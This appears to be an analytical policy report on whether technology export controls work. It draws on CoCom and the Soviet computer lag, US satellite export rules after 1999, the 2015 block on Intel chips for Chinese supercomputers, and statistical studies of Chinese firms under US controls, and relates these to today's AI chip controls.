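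The KGB set up Directorate T in 1963 to collect Western technology. By the early 1980s about 1,000 officers worked for it around the world, and some 60 officials at the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley sought chips and chip designs. John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence operations had supplied about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology that the USSR had acquired. Using papers from a KGB source code-named Farewell, the Pentagon calculated that Soviet collection had cut America's lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The Pentagon wanted stricter controls, so it had an incentive to produce a high estimate. It also attributed the whole change to collection, although Soviet engineers were also making advances of their own.

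Washington refused to license some computers, including the Cyber 76, a $13 million Control Data machine that Moscow had tried to buy for three years. Moscow said it wanted the machine for a UN-sponsored weather-forecasting system, and Control Data promised that its own technicians would look after it and that the company would report any change in its use. But the Pentagon and the National Security Agency used an earlier model, the Cyber 74, to interpret satellite data, break codes and track Soviet submarines, and American defence scientists objected to the sale. President Carter favoured the sale at first but changed his mind, and the Commerce Department refused the licence in 1977. The Cyber 76 could perform up to 12 million operations a second, compared with 1.5 million for the largest Ryad design, which was not yet in use.

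In the best-known breach of CoCom's rules, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, sold the Soviets advanced computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. The propellers made Soviet submarines much harder for NATO to track, and in 1987 US investigators traced them to the sale. Toshiba had earlier turned the Soviets down, but changed its mind when it learned that French companies were selling similar machines in violation of the rules. The French government defended the French sales by saying that the machines were only slightly above the limits and that CoCom did not work very well. A few machine tools were enough because the Soviet navy needed only a small number of propellers, but a computer industry needs thousands of machines working together, year after year, and these are much harder to smuggle.

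### The lag, machine by machine

In 1977 the CIA estimated that Soviet mastery of computers was about ten years behind the West's. The Soviet bloc had made roughly 1,700 Ryad computers in the five-year plan that ended in 1975, which the agency estimated was 10–15% of what planners had expected. The planned total was never published, and Goodman cites an estimate that output may have reached a third of it. The agency said it had little hard information on production and was less sure of the 1975 figures than of the earlier ones.

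The machines also fell short of their designs. The ES-1030 was supposed to perform 100,000 operations a second but reached only 60,000–70,000. All four models that the CIA compared had about a quarter of the memory in their original specifications. Poor integrated circuits were one of the main reasons. The Soviets had few circuits for Ryad until 1973, and the military took the best.

The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) reviewed the industry again, mostly by comparing the years in which each side first delivered equivalent civilian products.

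| Technology | Estimated US lead |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory | 3–5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 years |
| Mainframes (Ryad against IBM) | 7–8 years |
| Large multi-user and real-time software | 5–10 years |
| High-performance magnetic disks | about 10 years |
| Magnetic tape drives | about 18 years |
| Supercomputers | at least 9 years: first US delivery in 1976, no Soviet machine expected before 1985 |

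These figures understate the Soviet lag, because first delivery doesn't measure how many machines followed or how well they worked. The CIA thought that accounting for quantity, quality and cost would add about four years to the lag in mainframes. Measured by first delivery, though, the mainframe lag had held steady, with both generations of Ryad arriving seven or eight years after the IBM machines they imitated. The agency had predicted in 1980 that the gap would widen, and in 1985 it again predicted a wider gap, with the American lead growing by one to three years in every major computer technology by 1986.

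The Soviet lag was shortest in chips, which engineers could take apart and study, and much longer in disks and tapes.

### Denial or the planned economy

The 1985 assessment gives nine reasons for the lag, all internal to the Soviet Union. Central planners could not adjust quickly when a design or manufacturing process changed, so critical parts for new products ran short. Secrecy kept engineers from learning what colleagues elsewhere had done. Factories put production quotas ahead of quality, and managers had little to gain from trying anything new. Institutes designed machines that factories had to redesign before they could make them. The CIA also blamed feuds between ministries, poor customer support, a late start in computer-aided design, and officials' fear that computers would loosen their control of information.

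Goodman explains how quotas could produce the lags in the table. A computer plant's main target might be the number of processors it made, with peripherals a lesser target. Its managers would concentrate on processors and avoid beating the target by much, because this year's output could become next year's quota. Customer service barely counted. This explanation fits Ryad, whose weakest parts were its disks, printers and other peripherals, and these incentives would have existed with or without CoCom.

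But the CIA was describing Soviet industry, not trying to measure CoCom's effect. In the same assessment, it said that the Soviets could narrow particular gaps, at least for a time, if they obtained complete factories or production know-how from the West or Japan. In 1977 the agency had written that the bloc's record would have been even less impressive without what it had acquired from the West. Carl Hammer, a computer scientist at the American company Sperry Univac who often visited Soviet installations, told Time that Soviet designers were nearly equal to American ones but were held back by their chips. American engineers could put 10,000–50,000 components on a chip when Soviet engineers could put 500–2,000. CoCom tried to withhold chipmaking equipment, among other things.

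Three cases help to separate the explanations. The first is a factory in Yerevan that a Japanese company built for the Soviets and handed over in December 1976 with extensive documentation. It made plated-wire memory, which is expensive but withstands radiation and so suits military equipment. The plant could produce 120 million bits a year, more than its Japanese counterparts, but it made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months. The cause was poor Soviet base metals, not the Japanese equipment. Nobody had denied the Soviets this technology, yet they could not make the plant work. The technology was also of limited value, since the Japanese company itself stopped making plated-wire memory in 1976.

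East Germany also had a planned economy and faced the same CoCom rules, but its ES-1040 was well made, reliable and much closer to the IBM original than any Soviet model. The CIA attributed this partly to close cooperation with West German manufacturers and good access to Western components. Better access seems to have made a real difference to a planned economy with competent engineers.

Supercomputers are the strongest evidence that denial held the Soviets back. Eight years after Washington blocked the sale of the Cyber 76, they still had no machine comparable to the Cray-1, the leading American supercomputer. Soviet scientists often complained that this hampered research in physics and chemistry. The CIA thought the shortage had probably delayed, weakened or ruled out some military systems that needed very fast computers, such as ballistic missile defence. But domestic problems also seem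 to have contributed. The Elbrus, the Soviets' own attempt at a supercomputer, had slow disks and may have lacked an operating system that could run more than two processors.

Estimates of CoCom's overall effect are modest. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export controls and so was judging his own programme, wrote in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The economist Philip Hanson, in a 1981 study of Soviet technology imports, thought the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. Cappiello goes further, arguing that the policies of both sides together widened the gap far more than either expected. Nobody can divide the lag precisely between the controls and the planned economy, because both were in place throughout. But the gap opened in the 1950s, when Soviet officials did not much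 want computers, and it persisted in technologies where they had Western help. CoCom probably added some years to a lag that the Soviet economy had mostly created.

The Soviet case offers little evidence that denying a rival technology makes it a formidable competitor. By 1979 Soviet hardware output was second only to America's, according to Goodman, but the country was making more computers than it could support in the field, and its industry still depended on Western designs and tools.

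### Three lessons, and what is different about China

One of three lessons that Lind and Mastanduno draw from CoCom for the controls on China is that controls spread. The United States first controlled goods with clear military uses, but civilian technology also contributes to military power. In 1976 the Bucy Report, written for the Pentagon, recommended controlling design and manufacturing know-how as well as products. It also raised concerns that even ordinary commercial computers would accustom Soviet society to advanced technology. Presidents also used controls to punish Moscow for its conduct, and members of Congress punished officials who seemed lax. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that he had "fought a battle" every day to keep the list of controlled technology short.

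Their second lesson is that controls leak, and that the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because it could not absorb the technology it obtained. The third is that controls damage alliances. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, Washington extended its sanctions to European companies working on a Soviet pipeline. This had almost no effect on the Soviet Union, but Margaret Thatcher, a close ally, said "We have been deeply wounded by a friend", and European governments told their companies to fulfil their contracts.

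Lind and Mastanduno argue that technology denial is harder against China than it was against the Soviet Union. Trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded 10% of CoCom members' total trade. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so those governments have far more to lose, and Beijing can retaliate by withholding critical minerals. There is also no longer a body whose decisions bind all the suppliers at once. After Washington announced its chip controls, Chinese companies stockpiled lithography machines before its partners followed. They nevertheless advise against a new CoCom, because it would force allies to choose sides openly.

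Market size affects engineering as well as diplomacy. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. American manufacturers said that high volumes quickly exposed faults in a process and so raised yields. Soviet factories never had enough customers to learn this way. Chinese factories do, although that doesn't show how far their output has progressed since 2022. Many of China's technology companies are also private and compete for customers at home and abroad, which gives them a far stronger reason than a Soviet plant manager had to make a new machine work.

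These differences make the Soviet Union a weak precedent for either side. If Soviet backwardness had mostly domestic causes, supporters of chip controls cannot cite it as proof that denial works. The CoCom record also does not support Lind and Mastanduno's suggestion that controls may be speeding up Chinese innovation. Their suggestion depends on recent successes by companies such as Huawei and the AI developer DeepSeek, which might have done as well or better with American chips.

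Two other differences make denial easier today. First, CoCom tried to police a long list of goods that many companies could supply, while only ASML sells EUV machines. Second, the CIA judged in 1985 that the Soviets had enough computers for important projects that needed only a few machines, whereas developing the most capable AI models takes tens of thousands of advanced chips at a time. A country that can steal a design or smuggle a few machines may still be unable to get that many chips.

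## Satellites after 1999 and supercomputers after 2015

Western controls covered the Soviet computer industry almost from its start, so historians cannot compare how it did with and without them. Two later controls on China have clear starting dates. In March 1999 the United States began treating all commercial communications satellites as munitions, and in 2015 it emerged that Washington had refused to let Intel supply processors for China's biggest supercomputers. Critics of chip controls say both backfired. Lewis writes in *H200* that the satellite rules cost American companies customers while China went on to build one of the world's most successful rockets.

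### Three lost satellites and a new law

In 1988 the Reagan administration agreed to let Chinese rockets launch American-built satellites, because demand for launches was growing. Three of these satellites were then destroyed during launches on China's Long March rockets: Optus-B2 in 1992 and Apstar-2 in January 1995, both built by Hughes, and Intelsat 708 in February 1996, built by Loral. The rocket carrying Intelsat 708 tilted as it left the tower and exploded in a village near the launch site. *Satellites, Security, and Scandal* (Lamb, 2005) reports that the blast killed or injured more than a hundred people, although Chinese officials at first admitted to only six deaths.

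Insurers would not cover more launches until outside experts had reviewed China's explanation of the 1996 crash. A Loral executive chaired the review committee, which included Hughes engineers. *China: Possible Missile Technology Transfers* (Congressional Research Service, 2003) reports that the committee met in California and then in Beijing, interviewed more than 100 Chinese technical staff and produced over 200 pages of data and analysis. The committee agreed with the Chinese that a defective solder joint in the guidance system was to blame. Loral admitted that the committee gave the Chinese its report before consulting the State Department.

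The Commerce Department had decided that an existing licence covered the analysis of the 1995 and 1996 crashes, but congressional investigators said the companies needed State Department licences, according to The Space Review's *A short history of export control policy*. Loral settled the case for $20 million in 2002, and Hughes and its new owner, Boeing, agreed in 2003 to pay $32 million.

The reviews alarmed Congress because China's satellite launchers were closely related to its long-range missiles, so advice on one could improve the other. China reported 27 successful launches in a row from October 1996 to the end of 2002. Nobody has established how much American advice contributed to this record, since Chinese engineers had found the faulty joint themselves. At least three classified studies reportedly concluded that the help had harmed US security. By 2001, however, other reports had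 concluded that the help did not significantly aid China's nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*.

On 30 December 1998, a House committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, approved a classified report on China's acquisition of American technology. It reportedly concluded that 20 years of such acquisitions had harmed national security. Congress had already passed a defence bill that autumn to move satellites from the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses to the State Department's munitions list. The move took effect on 15 March 1999 and put satellites under ITAR, the rules for exporting weapons. Lamb argues that the change owed much to Republican hostility to President Clinton, then facing impeachment, and to the State Department's wish to regain authority it had lost to Commerce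 in 1996. The State Department interpreted its new powers broadly and applied them to satellite parts as well as whole satellites.

### What American makers lost

The American share of the satellite market fell after 1999, but estimates differ. A 2007 Air Force study, discussed in Hoffner's *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (CSIS, 2020), found a drop from 63% to 41%. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* gives a drop from 83% to 50%. The Los Angeles Times reported a third set of figures from a study by the satellite industry's trade association and the research firm Futron.

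| Reported by | What the share measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffner | Revenue from making satellites | 63% (1996–98) | 41% (2002–05) |
| The Space Review | Commercial communications satellites only | 83% (average before 1999) | 50% (by the mid-2000s) |
| Los Angeles Times | Commercial satellites in orbit, then the market in 2000 | 75% (average over a decade) | 45% (2000) |

The first two start from different levels because American companies were especially strong in communications satellites. The revenue series also appears to include satellites built for governments. It lags behind events because makers book revenue at launch, usually two or three years after the order and sometimes much later. Much of the 63% therefore came from satellites ordered in the early 1990s, when most were still on the munitions list. Hoffner points out that this makes 1996–98 a poor guide to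 the market without ITAR.

Orders show the effect of a new rule sooner. California's makers, who dominated the American industry, announced 13 orders for geostationary satellites (which stay above one spot on the equator) in 2000, down from 16 in 1998. European makers went from 6 orders to 16. California's share of the 29 orders in 2000 was 45%, which suggests that the industry study's figure for that year is a share of orders. On those numbers, the American share fell mainly because Europe won ten more orders than in 1998, while California won only three fewer. The shift came before the worst of the telecoms slump, but a single year with 29 orders is a small sample.

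The State Department replied that its licensing was not the only cause, because competition had increased and American satellites had suffered technical faults. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since the department was defending its own work and the trade association was lobbying to change the law. The association's director conceded that nobody could attribute all the losses to export controls. Lamb adds that exchange rates already made American exports expensive and that European governments were helping their own space companies. Hoffner blames much of the later fall in revenue on the dot-com crash, which bankrupted several satellite ventures.

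Some customers, however, said the rules had put them off. Intelsat, then the largest satellite operator, complained that American companies couldn't give it basic information early in a purchase, and said it was ready to pay slightly more to a foreign maker. Arabsat ordered two satellites from Europe's Astrium in 2003 instead of from its usual builder, Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared licensing delays. In the 2007 Air Force study, companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006 because of ITAR licensing. That was about 17% of the industry's foreign sales but about 1% of total US space revenue, most of which did not depend on exports.

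The American share was close to its old level by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, while satellites were still on the munitions list. Hoffner takes this as evidence that ITAR did not ruin the industry, though he allows that the share might have been higher without it. If the series includes government satellites, Pentagon orders could also have raised the American share without any foreign customer coming back. The safest conclusion is that American companies lost some foreign orders for several years because of the 1999 law, but the country kept its lead.

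### The "ITAR-free" satellite

In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began advertising an "ITAR-free" satellite, with no American parts covered by the munitions rules, so that customers could launch it on a Chinese rocket without US approval. The first one went up on a Long March rocket in April 2005. Alcatel's market share had risen from about 10% in 1998 to more than 20% in 2004, though The Space Review notes that the French state's part-ownership of the company may also have helped. Chinese operators stopped buying satellites subject to US rules and had ordered more than six from European and Israeli makers by 2006. Lewis says that the European Union also subsidised European companies to replace American parts suppliers.

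American officials arguing for reform often cited this apparent case of a control creating its own competitor, but Hoffner doubts that it mattered much. By 2013 Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's satellite business, had dropped the line. State Department investigators then found that the most profitable "ITAR-free" model, the Spacebus 4000, had never been free of controlled parts. The company apparently had not known this, though it had a strong commercial reason to avoid American parts. American suppliers, including Aeroflex of New York, had sold components for the satellite without the necessary licences, and the government fined them.

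Congress let commercial satellites return to Commerce Department control from November 2014, by which time companies were selling almost no "ITAR-free" satellites. Hoffner thinks that falling defence budgets and a growing commercial market mattered more than French competition, and that Congress agreed because the ban on China stayed in place. A foreign-built satellite with even a small American part still cannot be sold to China or launched on a Chinese rocket. Under the Commerce rules, transferring the registration or ownership of an American satellite to someone in China counts as a controlled export, according to a document published by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China.

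### China's satellites and rockets

China launched its first satellite in 1970, nearly three decades before the law changed, and had launched 40 of its own by the end of 1997, including 17 recoverable reconnaissance satellites. The head of the Chinese Academy of Space Technology claimed in the 1990s that its communications satellites matched the capacity of advanced Hughes models but were behind in navigation and stabilisation. He hoped to sell satellites of world standard by 2000. China had therefore decided to build and export satellites before the ban.

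The ban hurt China's launch business first. Chinese rockets had been launching American satellites for foreign customers since 1990, but they made no commercial launches between 2000 and late 2003. "ITAR-free" satellites brought some of this work back after 2005, but it dwindled again when that satellite line ended. Most Western commercial satellites contain American parts, so a Chinese rocket still cannot carry them, however cheap or reliable it is.

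China did better at selling complete satellites. It had already begun marketing its DFH-4 model to countries wary of US rules, starting with Nigeria and Venezuela. Nigeria's satellite failed in orbit in 2008, and China replaced it three years later. Pakistan, Bolivia, Laos, Belarus and Algeria also bought Chinese communications satellites, several of them with Chinese loans. The large Western operators did not buy them, so the exports went mainly to governments buying their first or second satellite.

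The state programme grew much faster than the export business. China completed global coverage with BeiDou, its alternative to GPS, in 2020. It has kept crews aboard its own space station since 2022 and brought back the first samples from the far side of the Moon in 2024. It made 68 orbital launches that year and more than 80 in 2025, second only to the United States. But by the start of 2026 no Chinese rocket maker had landed the first stage of an orbital rocket for reuse, ten years after SpaceX first did it. SpaceX's Starlink already had about 6,000 satellites in orbit in 2024, when China began launching its broadband satellite networks in earnest.

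CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, studied satellite export controls to judge whether denying technology to a rival can slow it down. It concluded that the controls hindered rivals but could only delay a determined one, and that they became less effective as satellite technology spread. CSET also found that controls worked better where a few places dominated the supply chain. That was true of satellites only for a time, and European and Israeli makers were soon willing to sell. On this evidence, the ban probably delayed China in some technologies, but by an unknown amount, and there is no sign that it started China's programme.

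### Limits on computers in the 1990s

In the 1990s Washington tried to keep fast computers from China with a performance limit, as CoCom had. Officials rated machines in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, a forerunner of the TPP measure for AI chips. From 1996 civilian buyers in China could get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, and military buyers up to 2,000. Congress added further restrictions in the defence act for fiscal 1998, according to the House Select (Cox) Committee's *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC*.

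Ordinary computers soon reached the limits. In 1999 Apple made a television advertisement in which tanks surrounded its new desktop Mac, because the machine was fast enough to fall under the controls. By early 2002 the US government had raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times the 1996 civilian limit. Lewis thinks the controls encouraged China to invest in its own chip industry, but gives no figures for Chinese spending before and after them.

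By 2015 Washington was choosing its targets by buyer. It did so at a time when China's best machine depended on American processors.

### The refusal of Intel's processors

Tianhe-2, at the national supercomputing centre in Guangzhou, had been the world's fastest computer since June 2013. It had about 80,000 Intel Xeon processors and ran at 33 petaflops, or 33,000 trillion calculations a second. China planned to increase its speed to more than 110 petaflops in 2015 with new Intel chips, according to Silicon UK. In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to supply the project through Inspur, a Chinese computer maker. Intel applied and the department refused, the company confirmed to The Register (2015).

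In February 2015 the US government added four Chinese bodies to the Entity List (Federal Register, 2015): the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which had built Tianhe-2, and the supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. Officials believed the computers were being used in "nuclear explosive activities", according to eWeek's *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers*.

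In June 2016 the Chinese machine Sunway TaihuLight took first place on the Top500, the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. It ran at 93 petaflops, nearly three times the speed of Tianhe-2, and used slightly less power. Its 40,960 processors were Chinese-designed SW26010s, each with 260 cores, the units that do the calculating. *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine* (Feldman, 2016) described its memory as a weakness. TaihuLight had about 1.3 petabytes, slightly less than a Japanese computer with roughly a ninth of its speed. Jack Dongarra, who helps compile the ranking, nevertheless judged that it could run serious scientific programs and was more than "a stunt machine".

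### A processor already under way

Chinese engineers had published the basic design of TaihuLight's processor before the Entity List notice appeared, and companies usually need several years to design a new processor. TaihuLight still became a favourite example of backfire because its success followed the refusal.

*Cooperative Computing Techniques for a Deeply Fused and Heterogeneous Many-Core Processor Architecture* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2015) describes a chip with four management cores and 256 computing cores, the same numbers as in the 260-core SW26010. The journal received the paper in November 2013, nine months before the Commerce Department contacted Intel, and a revised version in October 2014. By then the team had a working prototype on FPGAs, reprogrammable chips that engineers use to imitate a processor before manufacturing it. They may have added some of the prototype work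 in revision, but they could hardly have started and finished it in the two months after Intel's notice.

*A homegrown many-core processor architecture for high-performance computing* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2015), a second paper from the same team, reports a prototype chip design with a peak speed of more than one teraflop (a trillion calculations a second). Two national research programmes funded the work. The journal received the paper in October 2014 and accepted it in November. *The Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2016), which describes the finished machine, cites the FPGA paper. China had used an earlier processor from the same ShenWei family in its BlueLight supercomputer in 2011. Feldman concluded in 2016 that the embargo probably had no effect on TaihuLight's timetable.

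The refusal may still have brought more money or urgency to the last stage, when the processor went from one teraflop to three, but the published papers are not enough to establish whether it did.

The effect on Tianhe-2 is easier to see. Observers had expected new Intel chips to take it to about 100 petaflops well before TaihuLight was ready. NUDT instead developed its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, to replace Intel's Xeon Phi chips, and the upgraded machine entered the Top500 in June 2018 at 61 petaflops. The upgraded machine was about three years late and slower than planned, but China also gained its own accelerator, so the case shows the effects that both sides predict.

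The refusal also seems to have changed Chinese plans for the next generation. In slides from September 2016, Dongarra (2016) summed up the new attitude as "Anything but from the US" and reported that China's five-year plan called for an exascale computer (1,000 petaflops) without American chips. However, he also listed a project by the Chinese company Sugon that might use processors from the American company AMD. Washington later blocked that option and others. In June 2019 it added Sugon and the Wuxi Jiangnan institute to the Entity List, stating in the Federal Register's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) that they and NUDT were leading China's exascale work. In 2021 it added Sunway Microelectronics and the Shanghai centre that designed the SW26010 (Federal Register, 2021).

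Chinese engineers still built an exascale successor to TaihuLight, using a 14-nanometre process several years behind the leading edge, according to The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech*. The article says SMIC made the original SW26010 processor. China could now design its own supercomputer processors, but SMIC relied on foreign chipmaking equipment, so China's factories could still be cut off from it. The October 2022 controls targeted those factories.

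China has largely stopped entering its newest machines in the Top500, so the ranking no longer tracks its progress. Lafayette reports in *National Supercomputing Centre and Sunway TaihuLight* that TaihuLight, unchanged since 2016, still ranked 24th in November 2025.

### How far two cases can go

Work on TaihuLight and on China's satellites was already under way before the controls, so the controls cannot have started it. This rules out the simplest version of the claim that the controls backfired. They could still have affected later budgets or plans, and Dongarra's slides suggest they did.

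Before-and-after comparisons of the satellite market also reflect the telecoms crash, the strong dollar and European industrial policy. A better test would compare satellite makers with other American aerospace exporters that faced the same exchange rates but no new licensing rules. None of the satellite estimates above does this. The supercomputer sample is a handful of machines, and their builders were partly military organisations that published only some of their work.

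Satellites and supercomputers also suited a determined state, because Beijing was the main customer and could pay for them whether or not they made a profit. TaihuLight needed only one set of about 41,000 processors, and its users were scientists willing to adapt their programs to an unfamiliar machine. AI companies buy far more chips, replace them every few years and have to earn a return on them. TaihuLight's success is therefore weak evidence that China could replace Nvidia on the same schedule.

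The satellite case is more useful for judging how controls hurt the country that imposes them, especially when they reach friendly buyers. Congress had China in mind in 1999, but ITAR applied to sales everywhere, and the clearest losses were orders from customers such as Intelsat and Arabsat. Lewis compares this with the AI Diffusion Rule, which also applied worldwide. His comparison is much weaker for controls aimed only at Chinese buyers, because those give customers in Canada or the Gulf less reason to look for another supplier.

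## Statistical studies of Chinese firms under US controls

Economists have used Chinese records of imports, research budgets and patents to make the kind of comparison that the satellite estimates lack, but they disagree about whether controls make Chinese companies more inventive. Companies that lost access to American goods after a 2007 rule did more research than similar companies that kept it. But companies put on the Entity List filed fewer and weaker patents, according to one estimate, and their research spending barely changed, according to another. Much of the disagreement arises because the economists studied different companies and measured different outcomes.

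### Difference-in-differences

Most of these studies use difference-in-differences. An economist takes a group of companies that a control affected and a group it did not affect, measures how much each group changed, and subtracts the second change from the first. The figures in this invented example are average patents per company per year.

| | Before the control | After the control | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
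| Companies that lost a supplier | 10 | 16 | +6 |
| Companies that did not | 8 | 12 | +4 |
| Difference | 2 | 4 | **+2** |

The affected companies gained six patents, but the unaffected companies gained four without losing a supplier, so the estimated effect of the control is two. Looking only at the affected companies would give an estimate of six. Comparing the two groups only afterwards would give four, because the affected companies started two patents ahead.

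That estimate is right only if the affected companies would also have gained four patents without the control. Nobody can check this directly, so economists look at whether the two groups followed similar trends in earlier years. They may also match each affected company with an unaffected one of similar size, growth and patent record.

The method also requires that the policy not affect the comparison group. Suppose fear of another ban led the companies that kept their suppliers to do more research, and this produced three of their four extra patents. Without any controls, each group would have gained only one patent, so the true effect on the companies that lost a supplier is five. The method still gives two, because any effect that the controls had on both groups cancels out.

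Economists call a result statistically significant if chance differences between companies would rarely produce one as large. An insignificant result may mean that the control had no effect, or that the sample was too small to detect one.

### Companies that lost American goods in 2007

In June 2007 BIS began to require licences for certain civilian goods whenever an exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. Its draft of July 2006 had covered 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 of them after public comments. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied about 10,400 Chinese companies, comparing those that had imported any of the 59 controlled categories before 2007 with those that had imported only the dropped ones.

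The rule reduced affected companies' imports of the controlled goods from the United States by 89.5% relative to the comparison group. Their imports of these goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers did not make up the loss.

Research rose at the same time. On average from 2007 to 2013, affected companies spent 49.1% more on R&D than before the rule, filed 41.3% more patent applications and named 30.4% more inventors on them, after subtracting the change in the comparison group. Patents related to the controlled goods rose by 65.1% and patents on other subjects by 41.6%, so the companies were not only trying to replace what they had lost. Private companies accounted for most of the increase. Companies that had never reported research spending responded about as strongly as those that had.

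Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods also responded, as the theory of directed innovation would predict for companies that suddenly faced less foreign competition. Their patent applications related to those goods rose by 361%, but from a low base of about two a year per hundred suppliers to about nine. Their other patenting did not change significantly.

This is the best statistical evidence for the backfire view, because the comparison goods came from the government's own list. But officials chose which goods to drop by looking first at military usefulness, then at how much the United States exported, and then at whether other countries sold the same thing. The two groups therefore had different mixes of products. Electrical machinery, which includes semiconductors, was the largest category among the controlled goods, while the dropped goods included many optical and surgical instruments.

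The main estimates of Liu and colleagues allow for differences between Chinese counties in each year, but not between industries. This matters because Chinese electronics companies were already in a patent boom. Research cited in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) found that makers of telecoms equipment and computers were especially likely to file patents for strategic reasons between 2007 and 2011. When Liu and colleagues matched companies on size, growth, past research and industry, the increases in patents and inventors remained, but the increase in R&D spending was no longer significant. A third method, which needed complete records for every company, gave estimates of similar size, but few were significant in the smaller sample.

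The supplier result has a weakness in how the study identified suppliers. It used tax invoices, which were available only from 2014, and assumed that the same companies had been suppliers since 2000. A company that became a supplier through its inventions after 2007 would appear in the 2014 invoices, but one that tried and failed might not.

The additional research also did not make the affected companies more successful in the years studied. Relative to the comparison group, their sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7%, and their profits did not change significantly. The study leaves open whether the extra patents led to lasting improvements in technology or productivity. The 2007 rule therefore seems to have led companies to do more research while leaving them slightly smaller, which is also compatible with the delay view.

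### Companies on the Entity List

The Entity List, which names companies rather than goods, produces a different result. In the World Bank working paper *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) searched a global patent database for Chinese companies on the list and found 182 among the roughly 28,000 Chinese companies that patented regularly. Their main estimates cover companies added between 2013 and 2019, each compared with companies in the same sector that had a similar patent record.

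Washington added the companies to the list in waves. A company listed in 2018 is a poor comparison for one listed in 2019, because it is still reacting to its own listing. Cao and colleagues therefore also used a newer technique that compares each company only with those not yet listed or never listed. Both methods gave results in the same direction.

Companies on the list filed 9.9% fewer patents than their matches. The drop was 14.0% when each patent was weighted by its citations within three years, relative to patents from the same year, field and patent office. The decline in high-technology patents grew two years after listing. Companies with the largest patent collections in their industries lost less, which suggests that strong companies can absorb more of the shock.

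The whole decline in patenting came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Companies without such partners did not patent less, and by some measures patented more. After listing, the average Chinese company had fewer American co-inventors on its patents and more from places such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The Entity List legally restricts exports, but it seems to have hurt these companies mostly by breaking up research partnerships.

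Other causes may have contributed. In the same period, the US Justice Department was pursuing suspected Chinese espionage under its China Initiative, which economists have found reduced collaboration between Chinese and American scientists. Cao and colleagues adjusted for sector-wide changes, but American inventors may have been especially wary of the well-known Chinese companies that also ended up on the list. A company under sanctions may also keep an invention secret rather than patent it, so the number of patents could fall without any loss of inventiveness.

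Hayakawa and Yang studied R&D spending rather than patents, because a company can change its research budget within months while a patent takes longer to appear. They followed manufacturers and IT companies listed on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2015 to 2022, and matched those that were added to the Entity List from 2018 onwards with similar ones that were not. They found no significant change in R&D spending.

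Several earlier studies reported that Entity List companies raised their research intensity, which some of the studies defined as R&D divided by total assets. Hayakawa and Yang found that the companies' assets fell by about 6% after listing while their R&D stayed the same. A company that spends 6 million yuan on research and has 100 million in assets has an intensity of 6%. If its assets shrink to 94 million, its intensity rises to about 6.4% without any additional research. Some of the evidence that sanctions spur innovation may therefore reflect only shrinking assets, although the fall in assets was not statistically significant under a second method.

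Government subsidies to the affected companies rose by about 23%, with the increase concentrated among those whose licence applications faced a presumption of denial. Research spending may therefore look unchanged only because subsidies prevented a cut. Companies whose applications got case-by-case review built up their inventories instead, presumably in case the rules became stricter. Hayakawa and Yang could follow companies only until the year after the US listed them, which is too short a time to see a new product or even most new patents. Their sample also leaves out Huawei, which is not publicly traded and which they describe as the main target of the sanctions. Huawei's R&D spending rose from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 161.5 billion in 2022.

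### Who took the Americans' place

A control on one company can also benefit others. In *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, Liu, Ruan and Zheng studied 46 Entity List companies on the Chinese stock market, 126 of their Chinese suppliers and 413 Chinese competitors. When the US announced a listing, the share prices of the Chinese suppliers rose by 3.48% more than market movements would predict, while those of American suppliers fell by 2.93%. All three Chinese groups then innovated more, as measured by patents, citations and the market value of patents. State-owned companies led the increase among suppliers and competitors.

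The competitors in this study were companies that imported the same kinds of American goods as the listed companies. Many had good reason to expect to be listed next, so their extra research may have been preparation rather than an attempt to take a rival's place. The study interprets it as an effort led by state companies to replace imports, which would make sense if Beijing was directing the response.

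Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied the same relationships mainly from the American side in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report. They used a commercial database of suppliers and customers to find American companies whose Chinese customers the US government had put on an export control list. In the weeks after an announcement, those suppliers lost 2.5% of their market value beyond what market movements would explain, an average of $857 million each. Multiplying that average by the 156 affected suppliers gives a total loss of about $130 billion.

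That figure is what investors thought the controls would cost, and they may have been pricing in further controls. But the affected suppliers' revenue also fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%, compared with American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry. Their capital spending did not fall significantly. Liu, Ruan and Zheng studied 160 American suppliers in different industries and also report a decline in the suppliers' innovation output, which CSIS did not find among leading chip companies.

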